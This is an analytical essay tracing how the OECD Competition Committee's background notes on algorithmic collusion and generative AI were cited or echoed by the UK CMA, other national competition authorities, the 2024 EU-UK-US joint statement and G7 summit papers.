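# How the OECD Competition Committee's work on AI has influenced antitrust regulators

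## The committee, its meetings and its papers on AI

The Competition Committee is a forum within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation in Paris with 38 member countries. Its delegates come mostly from competition authorities, the agencies that enforce antitrust law by prosecuting cartels, policing dominant firms and reviewing mergers. The European Commission and invited authorities from countries outside the OECD also take part. Since 2017 the committee has repeatedly examined artificial intelligence, starting with software that sets prices and later turning to generative AI and the computing infrastructure it runs on.

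The committee has no power over any national authority, and it cannot itself open a case, fine a company or block a merger. Any influence it has on antitrust regulators comes through what their officials read, hear and write around its meetings.

### How a roundtable works

The committee does much of its work in roundtables, which are sessions on a single subject. First, the Competition Division of the Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, writes a background note that surveys the subject and sets out questions for the delegates. Governments and authorities submit national contributions, which are papers about their own cases, studies and laws. Outside experts and business organisations may also write papers. In its paper for the June 2024 session on AI, *Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Competition* (2024), Business at OECD granted that the technology raises "legitimate and important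 questions" about whether and when authorities should step in. Delegates and experts then discuss the material, and the Secretariat writes up the discussion.

Seven countries and the business group submitted papers for the June 2017 roundtable on algorithms, according to the OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2018). Delegates also brought evidence. The European Commission reported that about half the respondents to its e-commerce inquiry tracked competitors' prices online. Ukraine's authority described a price-fixing case that had relied on exchanging information online, and the Russian and Singaporean authorities warned that price-setting software could help sellers coordinate. In these exchanges the four authorities, three of them from countries outside the OECD, were informing the OECD rather than learning from it.

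The background note for the 2017 session, the OECD's *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017), is dated 17 May. The committee discussed it on 23 June, and the final executive summary followed in September 2018. The background note for the 2024 session, the OECD's *Artificial intelligence, data and competition* (2024), came out in early May. The session took place in mid-June, and the OECD's *Summary of the Hearing on Artificial intelligence, data and competition* (2025) is dated 3 June 2025. The OECD called this session a hearing, but it drew on the same kinds of material as the 2017 session. Both times, the Secretariat's note came out a year or more before the final record of what the authorities said about it. This gap matters for tracing influence, because a reader who wants "the OECD view" in the meantime will probably pick up a paper by one to three members of staff.

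The OECD warns in its background notes that the opinions in them "do not necessarily reflect the official views of the Organisation" or of its members' governments. A footnote to the 2018 summary says that the summary "does not necessarily represent the consensus view of the Competition Committee".

Recommendations of the OECD Council, where the member governments sit, have a higher standing than background notes. They are soft law, so states that sign up are expected to follow them but cannot be compelled to. The Council adopted a Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence in May 2019, with five principles for trustworthy AI, and amended it in 2023 and 2024. According to the OECD, eight non-members had joined it by then, the G20 had based its own AI principles on it, and the EU's AI Act showed its influence. Authorities are not expected to follow a background note, so one that borrows from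 it has presumably found something useful in it.

### Pricing algorithms, 2017 to 2023

Antonio Capobianco, Pedro Gonzaga and Anita Nyeső of the OECD's Competition Division wrote the 2017 note *Algorithms and Collusion*. *Algorithms and Collusion* starts from economists' concept of collusion, which is coordination among competitors that raises profits above the competitive level. Colluding firms need a common policy, a way to monitor each other, and a way to punish firms that break it.

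Explicit collusion rests on a written or spoken agreement, while tacit collusion is coordination on higher prices without any agreement or communication. For example, two petrol stations on the same road may each keep prices high because each can see that the other would match a cut within the hour. Drivers would pay the same inflated price if the stations had agreed on it, but competition law generally forbids only the agreement. Economists have mostly regarded tacit collusion as a problem of markets with very few sellers, and the worry in 2017 was that software might spread it beyond such markets.

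The three examined how algorithms change each of the conditions that make collusion easier. They found that algorithms clearly help collusion in two ways, by making prices more transparent and by letting firms react to each other far more often. The effects on barriers to entry and on the number of firms are ambiguous. Algorithms may also increase innovation and differences in cost, which make collusion harder. In an annex, they worked through a standard model in which the speed of firms' reactions outweighs every other factor.

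In the textbook form of such a model, *n* firms share a monopoly profit equally. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit until they respond, *T* years later, and the price war that follows leaves everyone with nothing. If firms discount the future at a rate *r* a year, cheating does not pay so long as

1 − e^(−*rT*) ≤ 1/*n*.

The left side falls to zero as the delay approaches zero, so with instant retaliation any number of firms can sustain collusion. But the condition is very easy to meet. Ten firms discounting at 10% a year could sustain collusion even if retaliation took a full year, which is as much a reason to distrust the model as to fear the software. The OECD paper describes its assumptions as strong and notes that firms may fail to reach an outcome they could have sustained.

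They then described four kinds of algorithm that could help firms collude.

- **Monitoring algorithms** collect rivals' prices and retaliate automatically against anyone who departs from the agreed one. People still have to do the agreeing, so ordinary cartel law applies.
- **Parallel algorithms** make prices move together. In 2015 the US Department of Justice charged David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, over pricing software that he and other sellers had shared and programmed to carry out their agreement. A subtler version is the hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which competitors coordinate through a common third party. If rivals all buy pricing software from one supplier, their prices may align whether or not they meant them to.
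- **Signalling algorithms** announce an intention to raise prices. A human manager who tries this risks losing customers if nobody follows. Software could change a price for a moment in the middle of the night, when no shopper is looking but a rival's program is. US airlines did something similar without AI in the early 1990s, posting future fares in a shared database and waiting to see who matched them. The Justice Department settled that case, and the airlines agreed to stop announcing most increases in advance.
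- **Self-learning algorithms** might find their way to a collusive price by trial and error, with nobody having asked for it.

The last of these caused the most alarm, although it had the least support. That support came from simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a simple game about cooperation, and the three conceded that there was no empirical evidence yet of how algorithms affected prices in real markets.

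If software can produce the effects of a cartel without firms talking to each other, the law may need a different definition of "agreement". US courts have looked for a "meeting of minds", and parallel prices alone do not prove one. But two programs that adjust their prices in rapid turns until they converge look much like they are haggling. And if a firm's program copies the market leader's price in real time and the leader responds by raising it, the first move could be called an offer and the second an acceptance. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow wanted a broader reading of "agreement" because the harm is the same however firms bring it about. The American judge Richard Posner had also favoured a broad reading in the 1960s, but by 2015 he was warning against treating tacit collusion like express collusion. The antitrust scholar Donald Turner had objected to the broad reading in 1962, arguing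 that a firm which charges the best price it can, given what its rivals are doing, is only behaving rationally, and that it is hard to say what the law should order it to do instead.

The Secretariat found it "still very hard to draw firm conclusions" but said that a clearer definition would at least give businesses more certainty. It was more definite about liability. Most algorithms still followed human instructions, so the people and firms using them would generally be liable for the results, though their link to those results might weaken as software became more autonomous.

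On regulation the note is openly wary. It covers three possibilities, each with a cost attached:

- **Price caps** would blunt the incentive to innovate and could hand firms a ready-made number to collude around.
- **Slower price changes, or less published information,** would make collusion less stable, but would also deprive shoppers of information and markets of flexibility.
- **Rules on design** might, for instance, let a program respond to average prices in its industry but not to an individual rival's latest move. The authors thought this probably the least harmful of the three, although somebody would have to check that firms complied.

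A more basic difficulty was that no authority had yet found a case of collusion by self-learning algorithms, which made it hard to regulate against. The paper suggested starting with tools that authorities already had, such as market studies, remedies against software that helps firms collude, and closer scrutiny of mergers, including those that leave three or four large firms in a market rather than two. The published summary of the roundtable reaches much the same conclusion. Some participants wanted to rethink the law and others doubted that there was a gap to fill, but any change was to be gradual.

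The committee took up personalised pricing, meaning prices tailored to what a seller knows about each customer, in 2018 and hub-and-spoke arrangements in 2019. It returned to algorithms as a whole in June 2023. For that session, Capobianco and Daniel Westrik wrote the OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023), whose scope and structure follow papers that national authorities had already published. By then, most enforcement concerned self-preferencing, where a platform's algorithm favours the company's own products over those of its rivals, rather than collusion. Researchers still disputed the danger of collusion by self-learning software. Capobianco and Westrik thought the biggest collusion threat was several firms using one supplier's pricing program, a possibility that had taken up a few sentences in 2017. They pointed to research on German petrol stations and to US cases over hotel rates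 and apartment rents.

### Generative AI, from 2024

The committee first directly considered competition in the supply of AI at a session in June 2024. Its earlier work had looked at how algorithms affect competition in other markets. Richard May of the Competition Division wrote the background note for the session, and concentrated on foundation models: large AI models trained on broad data, on which many products can be built. He divided the business into training a model, fine-tuning it for a purpose, and deploying it to users. Training was the expensive part, with the computing reportedly costing $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

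May wrote that an authority should spend time on the sector only if problems left alone might do substantial damage and intervention could fix them. The risks he then described, often citing work by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, fall into three groups.

The key inputs for an AI developer are data, computing power and skilled people. One supplier reportedly produced up to 80% of specialised AI chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had large shares of cloud computing in several countries and were also building AI. A cloud company with market power might therefore have both the ability and the incentive to deny its rivals computing power. Copyright lawsuits could make privately held data more valuable, such as the YouTube video transcripts that Google controls. Firms that cannot afford to train foundation models would depend on the terms set by the firms that train them.

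**Access to users and ecosystems.** A company that already runs an operating system or sells office software can build its AI into that product, make its AI the default, or bundle the two. A newcomer with a good model may then struggle to reach users. This disadvantage could grow, since developers can use data from users to improve a model, and a better model attracts more users.

High fixed costs and such feedback could "tip" a market towards one or two firms without anyone breaking the law. Acquisitions could have the same effect, as could deals that stop short of acquisition. Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI, and had hired two of the three founders of the start-up Inflection as part of a licensing deal. Heads of competition agencies were already asking whether such hiring amounted to a merger.

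In the OECD paper, May called these risks speculative, said there was no evidence that they were impeding competition at the time, and noted that other analysts saw a lively market that early intervention might damage. He also wrote that "the stakes are too high not to give competition every chance".

His list of tools starts with the mildest. Authorities can monitor the sector and publish statements, which warns companies that they are being watched. They can run market studies and, in some countries, market investigations, which let an authority impose remedies without first proving a breach. They can review mergers if they have jurisdiction. Germany's authority had concluded in 2023 that it had none over Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, because OpenAI had lacked substantial operations in Germany when the earlier deals were made. Authorities can also bring cases for abuse of dominance,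 but these are slow, and dominance is hard to prove in such a new market. A case is easier to build against a firm that uses its power in an older market to get ahead in AI.

May knew of no completed enforcement action in generative AI markets. The closest was in France, where the competition authority fined Google €250 million in 2024 for breaking commitments the company had made in 2022, in part because Google had trained its Bard chatbot on publishers' content without telling them. May treated new regulation as a fallback. He favoured cooperation between authorities, with few reservations, because they all needed the same scarce expertise.

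May's note excluded competition in cloud services and had only a short chapter on how AI affects competition in other industries. The committee took up these two large subjects in 2025, cloud computing in June and AI in downstream markets in December. The December session also had a background note on AI infrastructure by Jackson and Hogg (2025). Hogg had commented on the draft of May's note the year before. The reviewers of the new note included May and, eight years after the first note on algorithms, Capobianco.

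## How agencies' own papers cite the committee

A few weeks after the 2017 roundtable, the competition lawyer Jay Modrall called the papers written for it "the most authoritative discussion of algorithms and collusion to date" (*OECD Workshop Addresses Algorithms and Collusion Issues*, 2017). If competition authorities agreed, they should have cited the papers in their own work on algorithms. The UK's authority did, but sparingly, and often for something other than the Secretariat's analysis of collusion.

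### The UK's 2018 paper

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *Pricing algorithms*, a study of pricing software, in October 2018. Two of the 73 footnotes in its main text cite material from the roundtable.

One of the CMA's citations is to a paper by Avigdor Gal, a computer scientist who wrote for the committee's session as an outside expert. Gal argued that algorithms spread because data became much more plentiful, not because the algorithms got better. The CMA used this argument to explain why data matter to pricing software.

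The other citation, at paragraph 5.26, is to the background note by Capobianco, Gonzaga and Nyeső. The CMA took from it an argument about how markets become transparent. A firm that wants software to set its prices must first collect detailed, up-to-date information on its competitors, so it has a reason to automate the collection. Once a few firms have done this, the others fall behind unless they do the same. Eventually every firm in the industry is watching the others in real time, which none would have done without the prospect of an advantage from algorithmic pricing.

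The CMA gave this as the first of three reasons why pricing software might make tacit collusion more likely. The second was that firms can respond to each other faster, and the third was that software may be better than people at working out the most profitable collusive price. The CMA returned to transparency in its conclusions, finding that the main effect of algorithms was to worsen familiar risk factors, "such as transparency and the speed of price setting". The one citation of the Secretariat therefore supports a point that mattered to the CMA. However, economists commonly list transparency among the things that help cartels, and the OECD's contribution was its account of firms racing to collect data.

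The CMA called its source "a paper by the OECD" in the text and credited the Secretariat only in the footnote. The disclaimers on background notes are meant to prevent this kind of confusion between the Secretariat and the OECD. The CMA didn't cite the official summary of the roundtable, published the month before.

The CMA's study left out legal questions, so it had no occasion to cite much of the 2017 note, including the note's most contested question of whether the law needs a wider definition of "agreement". On its web page for the study, *Pricing algorithms research, collusion and personalised pricing* (2018), the CMA described the work as economic research without "any legal analysis".

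### Where the CMA got its scenarios

The CMA took the framework for its chapter on collusion from two law professors, Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, who had described three ways in which software might lead firms to collude tacitly. In the hub-and-spoke scenario, competitors set prices with the same algorithm or the same pool of data. In the "predictable agent" scenario, each firm designs its own software, but the programs react to events so predictably that rivals can follow a price leader and expect retaliation if they undercut it. The "autonomous machine" scenario is the familiar one of self-learning software.

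Ezrachi and Stucke also submitted a paper to the OECD roundtable, *Algorithmic Collusion* (2017), and the Secretariat's four kinds of algorithm cover much the same ground under different names. Despite this overlap, there is no good reason to credit the OECD for the three scenarios in the CMA's paper. The CMA cited a 2015 working paper and the 2016 book *Virtual Competition*, both of which came out before the roundtable.

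Nor did the CMA simply repeat what it had read. On the hub-and-spoke scenario it objected that using the same software does not make firms collude, because each of them can still earn more in the short run by changing the software and undercutting the rest. It also asked how a firm would even know what software its rivals were using. The CMA worried more about competitors who hand their pricing over to one intermediary. There it wanted to know:

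- how much of the market the intermediary covers;
- whether its software uses private data from several clients when setting a price for one of them;
- whether the software aims to maximise the clients' joint profit, as it might if the intermediary earns a share of all their sales.

It concluded that hub-and-spoke collusion was the most immediate risk of the three, because it only requires firms to adopt the same pricing model. The other two depended on software becoming more advanced and widespread.

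The CMA disagreed with Ezrachi and Stucke's suggestion that firms could collude on a public price while making secret, personalised offers to their most valuable customers. It could not see how the collusion would survive, because a firm could also use secret offers to take customers from its rivals without their noticing, and would have no reason to stop at the most valuable ones.

### The UK's 2021 paper

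The CMA's *Algorithms* (2021) is a broader study, but none of its 190 footnotes cites the Secretariat's 2017 note. Three cite the OECD for other things.

In footnote 19, the CMA cites itself by referring readers to the UK's contribution to the committee's session on personalised pricing, which sets out the CMA's position.

Footnote 21 cites the EU's contribution to the same session. The CMA relied on it for the finding that nobody had detected personalised advertised prices in the EU on any significant scale, and recommended ten of its paragraphs as a good summary of studies carried out between 2013 and 2018. The CMA had already described the largest of those studies, which the European Commission had ordered, in 2018, so the EU's contribution saved it some work but apparently gave it little new information. In that study, researchers posing as shoppers in eight countries found price differences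 in only 6% of tests, with a median difference of less than 1.6%.

The third citation, in footnote 168, is to the OECD's AI Principles, which appear in a long list of ethical guidelines for AI. The principles come from the OECD Council, not the Competition Committee.

The CMA's brief history of the debate on collusion starts with Ezrachi and Stucke's book, followed by the CMA's own 2018 study and reports by other competition authorities. Footnote 100 names two of those reports, a joint French-German study and a Portuguese paper. The history does not mention the 2017 roundtable.

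There are fairly innocent explanations. The 2017 note was getting old, and by 2021 the CMA could cite the kind of real-market evidence that the note lacked. Economists had found that German petrol stations raised their margins by around 9% after adopting pricing software, but only if they had competitors nearby, and only after about a year. Others had shown in simulations that fairly simple learning programs could reach collusive prices and punish departures from them. Collusion also takes up only a few pages of the CMA's study. The rest deals mostly with manipulative design, discrimination, platforms that favour their own products, and ways of inspecting software.

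The note may have influenced the 2021 study indirectly, because the CMA said that study built on the 2018 one, which does cite the note. But information presented at the roundtable could also reach the CMA by other routes. The European Commission presented a finding from its e-commerce inquiry at the 2017 session, but the CMA took the details from the inquiry's own report: 53% of retailers tracked competitors' prices, 67% of those used software to do it, and 78% of the software users then adjusted their own prices. Multiplying the three gives the CMA's figure of roughly 28% of retailers who both tracked prices with software and acted on the results.

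### France, Germany and Japan

The CMA pointed to *Algorithms and Competition* (2019), a joint study by the Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt. It also uses three scenarios. In the first, software helps carry out an agreement that people have already made. In the second, a third party supplies competitors with the same or coordinated algorithms. In the third, each firm's own algorithm comes to align with the others. Within the second scenario, the study distinguishes software that aligns prices through its code from software that aligns them through the data it draws on.

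The two authorities concluded that existing law could deal with the situations considered so far, and that it was too early to say whether it would need to change. The OECD Secretariat had reached nearly the same conclusion two years earlier. However, the authorities based their reasoning on the EU treaty's ban on anticompetitive agreements and on two 2016 judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. Under those judgments, a central question is whether a firm knew what a third party was doing or could reasonably have foreseen it. Many competition lawyers would have been just as cautious without reading the OECD's work, so the similar conclusions are weak evidence that the authorities borrowed from it.

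Commentators sometimes make the connection to the OECD themselves. Massolo's (2020) *The Autorité de la concurrence and Bundeskartellamt report on "Algorithms and Competition"* mentions the OECD's attempt to define algorithmic collusion. Massolo worked at Italy's competition authority, so at least one official there evidently knew the OECD's vocabulary. This is not evidence of what the French and German authorities had used.

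A much clearer case comes from Japan, although it concerns "dark patterns", website and app designs that steer people into choices they did not intend. In a discussion paper on them, a research centre within the Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC) adopted seven categories from a 2022 OECD report, including nagging, obstruction and forced action. The researchers filled these categories with 26 practices that appeared in at least three of five reports, by the OECD, the US Federal Trade Commission, the European Commission, two UK regulators and the EU's data protection board.

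The discussion paper took its categories from the OECD, but drew the material in them from the OECD and four other sources. The 2022 report came from the OECD's consumer protection work, not from the Competition Committee, and the discussion paper does not represent the JFTC's official views. Still, Japan presented the paper to the committee in its contribution to a June 2026 session, published as the OECD's *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026), with the practices sorted under the OECD's headings.

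Clear citations of OECD material by authorities include these:

| Authority | Document | OECD item cited | Use made of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK (CMA) | 2018 study of pricing algorithms | Secretariat's 2017 background note | Explains how pricing software can make a market more transparent |
| UK (CMA) | 2018 study of pricing algorithms | Gal's expert paper for the 2017 roundtable | Attributes the spread of algorithms to the growth of data |
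| UK (CMA) | 2021 study of algorithmic harms | UK contribution on personalised pricing | Directs readers to the CMA's own position |
| UK (CMA) | 2021 study of algorithmic harms | EU contribution on personalised pricing | Supports the finding that personalised advertised prices are rare |
| UK (CMA) | 2021 study of algorithmic harms | OECD AI Principles (not the committee's work) | One entry in a list of ethical guidelines |
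| Japan (JFTC research centre) | Discussion paper on dark patterns | 2022 report on dark patterns (not the committee's work) | Provides seven categories for sorting practices |

Only the first row shows an authority using analysis that the Secretariat wrote for the committee. In the next three, the CMA used the committee's archive to find papers that the Secretariat didn't write, including the CMA's own.

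### What the OECD took from the authorities

The OECD's papers cited the agencies more than the agencies' papers cited the committee. In the OECD's 2023 background note, Capobianco and Westrik listed reports on algorithms that authorities in ten countries published between 2019 and 2021. The list includes the CMA's 2021 study, the French-German study, a Japanese report and papers from Portugal, the Netherlands and four Nordic countries. Capobianco and Westrik wrote that their own note "adopts a similar scope and structure".

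The section on investigations in the OECD's 2023 paper clearly resembles the CMA's 2021 study. The CMA divided the available methods by whether an authority can access a company's data and software. Without access, an authority can send in mystery shoppers, copy prices from websites or invent customers with different browsing histories. With access, it can run the code on test data or use the results of the company's own experiments. The OECD sorted auditing techniques into two tables on the same basis. Both papers also discussed the specialists that authorities need to hire and "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms try out products under supervision, and both used the Australian authority's case against the hotel comparison site Trivago as an example.

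Capobianco and Westrik listed eleven functions that algorithms perform, based partly on a list by the Dutch authority, and concentrated on five of them because the authorities' papers had mostly done so. They used surveys by several authorities as evidence of how many firms use pricing software. They also kept the Secretariat's 2017 definition of an algorithm, which they admitted might be outdated, and its explanation of how AI, machine learning and deep learning are related.

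They also explained that they had widened their subject beyond collusion, the focus of the 2017 roundtable, because competition authorities' later experience had shown that algorithms could harm competition in other ways. This is better evidence of influence than any of the citations in the table, because the people who changed course gave the reason themselves.

In 2018, the CMA identified shared pricing software as the most immediate collusion risk, five years before the OECD reached much the same view. The OECD may have reached that view independently, because it relied on later research and US cases.

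The OECD had drawn on the authorities' work before the 2023 note. In 2021, it cited the French-German study and the Australian authority's inquiry into digital platforms. May relied on the CMA again for his 2024 note on generative AI.

Authorities also bring their earlier work to the committee. The Bundeskartellamt based the conceptual parts of its contribution to the 2023 session on the study it had written with its French counterpart. Japan's 2026 contribution, besides the material on dark patterns, presented the report that the OECD had listed in 2023. That report came from a group of outside experts in engineering, economics and law. According to Amato's *Algorithms and AI Under Scrutiny by the Japan Fair Trade Commission* (2021), they met eight times between July 2020 and March 2021. Such contributions can bring a finished report to a new audience five years later, even if the committee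 had no part in producing it.

### What a citation can prove

A citation shows that someone at the agency knew of a document and used it, but not that it changed anyone's mind. The CMA, for example, cited Ezrachi and Stucke far more than it cited the OECD, and then spent several pages explaining where it thought they were wrong.

Missing citations are hard to interpret as well. In its 2018 chapter on risk factors, the CMA wrote that an algorithm could monitor prices, introduce parallel conduct, signal intentions to competitors "or just learn to coordinate". The Secretariat's background note lists the same four kinds of algorithm in the same order. The CMA gave no source for the sentence, but it had cited the note about twenty pages earlier, so it very probably got the list from there. If so, a count of footnotes would miss one of the clearest traces of the committee's work in the study. The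 CMA nevertheless called mechanisms of this sort "quite speculative" and expected it to be difficult to find evidence of them.

Other resemblances are weaker evidence of the committee's influence. The CMA observed that if retaliation is immediate, cheating on a collusive price is never profitable, however little firms care about the future. The model in the Secretariat's 2017 annex implies the same, but this is a standard result that the CMA's economists would not have needed to learn from the OECD.

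Without the Secretariat's note, the CMA's 2018 study would have lacked a paragraph on transparency and probably the list of four mechanisms, but it would still have had its three scenarios and its ranking of the risks. The 2021 study would have lacked a useful summary of European research. Without the authorities' reports, Capobianco and Westrik would have needed another model for their outline and would have lacked part of their classification and much of their evidence on how common pricing software is.

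Two studies by one authority are weak evidence about the others. The CMA has its own data scientists and ran its own tests for personalised pricing, on 30 products at ten retailers' websites. An authority that cannot afford such staff and tests may well depend more on the Secretariat.

Influence through conversation is even harder to trace. While preparing the 2018 study, CMA staff spoke to other competition authorities about their experience of investigating algorithms. By 2021 the CMA had also helped set up a group for authorities' data scientists under a cooperation framework separate from the OECD. An idea that officials picked up in these conversations could have started in a committee meeting or in any of the agencies involved, and the footnotes would not show which.

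## The July 2024 joint statement and the G7's use of OECD papers

The committee held its hearing on generative AI on 13 June 2024. Forty days later, the competition authorities of the EU, the UK and the US published a joint statement on the same subject. The statement's main ideas came from the UK's CMA, and the OECD probably contributed little, although all three jurisdictions' authorities had spoken at its hearing. OECD papers have a better documented route to the authorities through the G7, a forum of seven large advanced economies and the EU, because G7 presidencies have asked for them.

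### What the four agencies agreed

Four officials signed the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (2024): Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner; Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive; Jonathan Kanter, head of antitrust at the US Department of Justice; and Lina Khan, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

The July 2024 joint statement described three main risks. A few companies might control the chips, computing power, data and expertise needed to develop foundation models, and so gain too much influence over how the technology develops. Large digital firms might use AI to extend their existing market power, for instance through their control of the channels by which AI services reach people. Partnerships, investments and other arrangements between key players might let major firms undermine or co-opt potential rivals.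 The four authorities accepted that some of these arrangements may do no harm.

They also warned that algorithms could allow competitors to share sensitive information, fix prices or collude in other ways. The final passage covers harm to consumers, such as the deceptive use of their data to train models. Of the signatories, only the CMA and the two US agencies have consumer protection powers, so only they promised to watch for such harm.

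The statement has three principles. "Fair dealing" means that firms with market power should not use it to shut others out. "Interoperability" means that AI products and their inputs should work with each other, and the agencies promised to examine closely any claim that this would reduce users' privacy or security. "Choice" means that customers should be able to switch, and that incumbents should not use investments in newcomers to get around merger control.

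None of this created new powers. Vestager and colleagues promised to use the powers they had, and wrote that their decisions would "always remain sovereign and independent". The CMA added that signing would not alter its merger reviews of Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and Inflection, or of Amazon's with Anthropic. Companies got a rather vague warning. A commentary on JD Supra, a website where law firms publish articles, criticized the statement's scope as unclear and advised companies to consider whether an authority might plausibly see their market as an AI market.

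### Where the three risks came from

The three risks had already appeared in the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2024), an update on its study of the sector. The CMA published it on 11 April, 25 days before the date on the May background note for the OECD hearing. The CMA knew of more than 120 foundation models released since the previous September, but it was worried that the same few incumbents were present at every stage of the business. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple were active to varying degrees in supplying inputs, developing models and selling the products built on them, often through partnerships with smaller developers.

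| Risk in the joint statement | CMA, April 2024 | Closest headings in the OECD's background note, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of key inputs | Firms that control critical inputs may restrict access to them | Availability of data; access to compute; labour markets and entrepreneur entry |
| Extension of existing market power | Powerful incumbents could distort customers' choice of AI services | Bundles, switching costs and ecosystems |
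| Arrangements between key players | Partnerships could strengthen existing market power | Acquisitions and partnerships |

The wording in the middle column comes from the CMA's announcement of the update. All three documents cover the same ground, as you would expect from three sets of competition specialists looking at one industry, so their arrangement is more revealing than the overlap in content. May spread the inputs over several headings and discussed partnerships before any of them, whereas the joint statement lists the CMA's three risks in the same order as the CMA.

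May also credited the CMA. A box in the OECD note lists the three risks from the April update, and he cited the CMA for the point that a partnership can have much the same effect as an acquisition. The OECD therefore cannot have originated the three risks, though it may have passed them on.

The principles have a more mixed origin. The CMA had six principles, which were access, diversity, choice, fair dealing, transparency and accountability. According to JD Supra's *The UK's CMA and AI Foundation Models*, the CMA had earlier proposed a seventh, flexibility, which it merged into choice. Fair dealing and choice went into the joint statement under the same names. Interoperability is not one of the six, but May discussed it several times. He thought, for example, that small specialist firms would find it easier to enter the market if their tools worked alongside other companies' products. But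 he also pointed out that the EU's Digital Markets Act already imposed interoperability obligations on large platforms. The Commission enforces that law, so it had little need for the OECD to suggest the idea.

The strongest evidence of OECD influence is probably a smaller point in the statement. Vestager and colleagues worried that writers and other creators might have too few buyers for their work, which would let AI companies dictate terms. This concern isn't among the CMA's three risks, but May had noted that purchasing power could affect AI firms' suppliers, including content providers. The link is still weak, because he gave the point only a few words in a paragraph mostly about other things.

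The agencies also had their own concerns about partnerships before the OECD note came out. The CMA began looking into Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI in December 2023. In January 2024 the Commission said it would check whether it could review Microsoft's investment, and the FTC ordered companies to provide information on such deals.

### What the hearing could have added

None of the signatories' agencies appears to have submitted a paper for the June hearing. The OECD's collection of summaries, dated 6 June, has contributions from Austria, Greece, Peru, Singapore, Türkiye and the business group. The EU, the UK and the US spoke at the hearing.

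The UK delegate went through the CMA's six principles and three concerns, according to the OECD's summary of the hearing. The EU instead listed bottlenecks in critical inputs, new anticompetitive practices alongside familiar ones such as bundling, and acquisitions that eliminate a competitor. It also said that a partnership between a large company and a small one might not affect competition in the same way as one between two major players. The US delegate argued that modest intervention at the right time could avoid the need for a larger one later. The UK agreed, and rejected a "wait and see approach". Six weeks later the four agencies promised to act before risks became "entrenched or irreversible harms".

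So the EU had one list of concerns in June and endorsed the CMA's list in July. The hearing may have helped the agencies see how close their views were. But the CMA's list had been public for two months by then, and according to the May note, the CMA was consulting in the US as well as in the UK. The agencies could have settled on the same text without meeting in Paris. The summary is also a poor guide to the exact words anyone used, because it was published much later.

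The joint statement does not mention the OECD. Its closest acknowledgement is a remark that the agencies had recognised AI's potential "in a variety of documents and fora", which could include the committee but also many other bodies. The CMA did credit its own work, calling the statement "the latest step in the CMA's work on AI foundation models".

The July 2024 joint statement would very probably have read much the same if the OECD had published nothing on generative AI. The OECD's May 2024 note suggested that authorities publish statements on the sector, and three jurisdictions did so in July, but authorities were already doing this before the note. Its main example was a paper that Portugal's competition authority had published in November 2023. It also cited a March 2024 statement on digital skills by the International Competition Network, another forum for competition agencies.

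### After the signatories left

Three of the four signatories left their posts within about six months. Vestager's term at the Commission ended in November 2024, Kanter left the Justice Department in December, and Khan stopped chairing the FTC in January 2025. The agencies had agreed no timetable or review date, so their successors could let the statement lapse without announcing it.

The UK CMA's April 2024 paper was about competition and consumer protection. The project's later web page, *AI Foundation Models*, adds investment, productivity and growth to what the agency considers when it monitors AI markets. The CMA now treats AI as part of its other work and says only that it may publish further updates "from time to time".

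Officials in Brussels turned their attention to Europe's dependence on American companies. In June 2026 the Commission announced measures to promote European AI, as Chan (2026) reported in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*. That month the US government barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company responded by suspending them for everyone. The joint statement addressed the risk that companies might restrict access to AI, but it did not address restrictions by governments, including the US government, to which two of the signatory agencies belong.

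EU and US officials still discuss AI and competition in public, but they focus on different questions. In Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, the EU's top enforcer raises concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. A senior US official wants to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they pose an antitrust problem. The 2024 statement does not discuss such collaborations.

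### Papers written for the G7

The country that holds the G7 presidency hosts a yearly summit of the G7's competition authorities. Several presidencies have asked the OECD for a paper on the summit's topic, starting with Germany in 2022. Under Japan in 2023, the OECD compared new laws that set rules for digital platforms in advance, and under Italy in 2024 it looked for patterns in platforms' conduct and in the cases authorities had brought.

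For 2025, Canada chose algorithmic pricing as the topic and asked for a background paper, which the OECD produced as *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025). The OECD presented it to the authorities in Ottawa on 1 and 2 October "to inform the discussions", according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Canada hosts G7 Summit discussing competition issues related to algorithmic pricing* (2025). The request, author and audience are all on record for this paper, whereas what the OECD contributed to the joint statement can only be guessed at.

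The paper mostly summarises what the authorities had already found. The OECD covered agreements between suppliers and retailers, as well as the familiar worries about cartels run by software, hub-and-spoke arrangements and self-learning programs. On self-learning programs, it reported that companies and others consulted by Japan's authority considered parallel pricing by algorithms "somewhat unrealistic", partly because firms analyse their data in different ways.

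The OECD added most by putting national approaches side by side. Suppose that competing shops all use one supplier's pricing software:

- In the EU, a judgment about a Lithuanian booking system called E-Turas suggests that firms which knew of a common pricing restriction can be presumed to have joined in. They can rebut this by publicly distancing themselves from the restriction, reporting it to the authorities, or producing other evidence, such as discounts that regularly went beyond the permitted limit.
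- In Japan, the firms may break the law if they share an understanding that the software will coordinate their prices, even if they never talk to each other. If they don't know, the supplier may itself be guilty of monopolisation, provided that it supplies most of the pricing software in that market.
- In the UK, pricing software may draw on public data, but the CMA's 2023 guidance warns that feeding several competitors' confidential information into one company's pricing tool could amount to collusion.

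An official preparing a case or a guideline could use a comparison like this, and no single authority had much reason to write it.

In the paper, the OECD drew on the committee's earlier work, citing the Secretariat's notes from 2017 and 2023 and the European Commission's contributions to both sessions. In 2017 the Commission had explained how a manufacturer's minimum price could spread to shops that never agreed to it, if those shops use software that matches their competitors' prices. Eight years later the OECD presented the same argument to the G7. Most delegates would probably not have looked for it in old roundtable papers.

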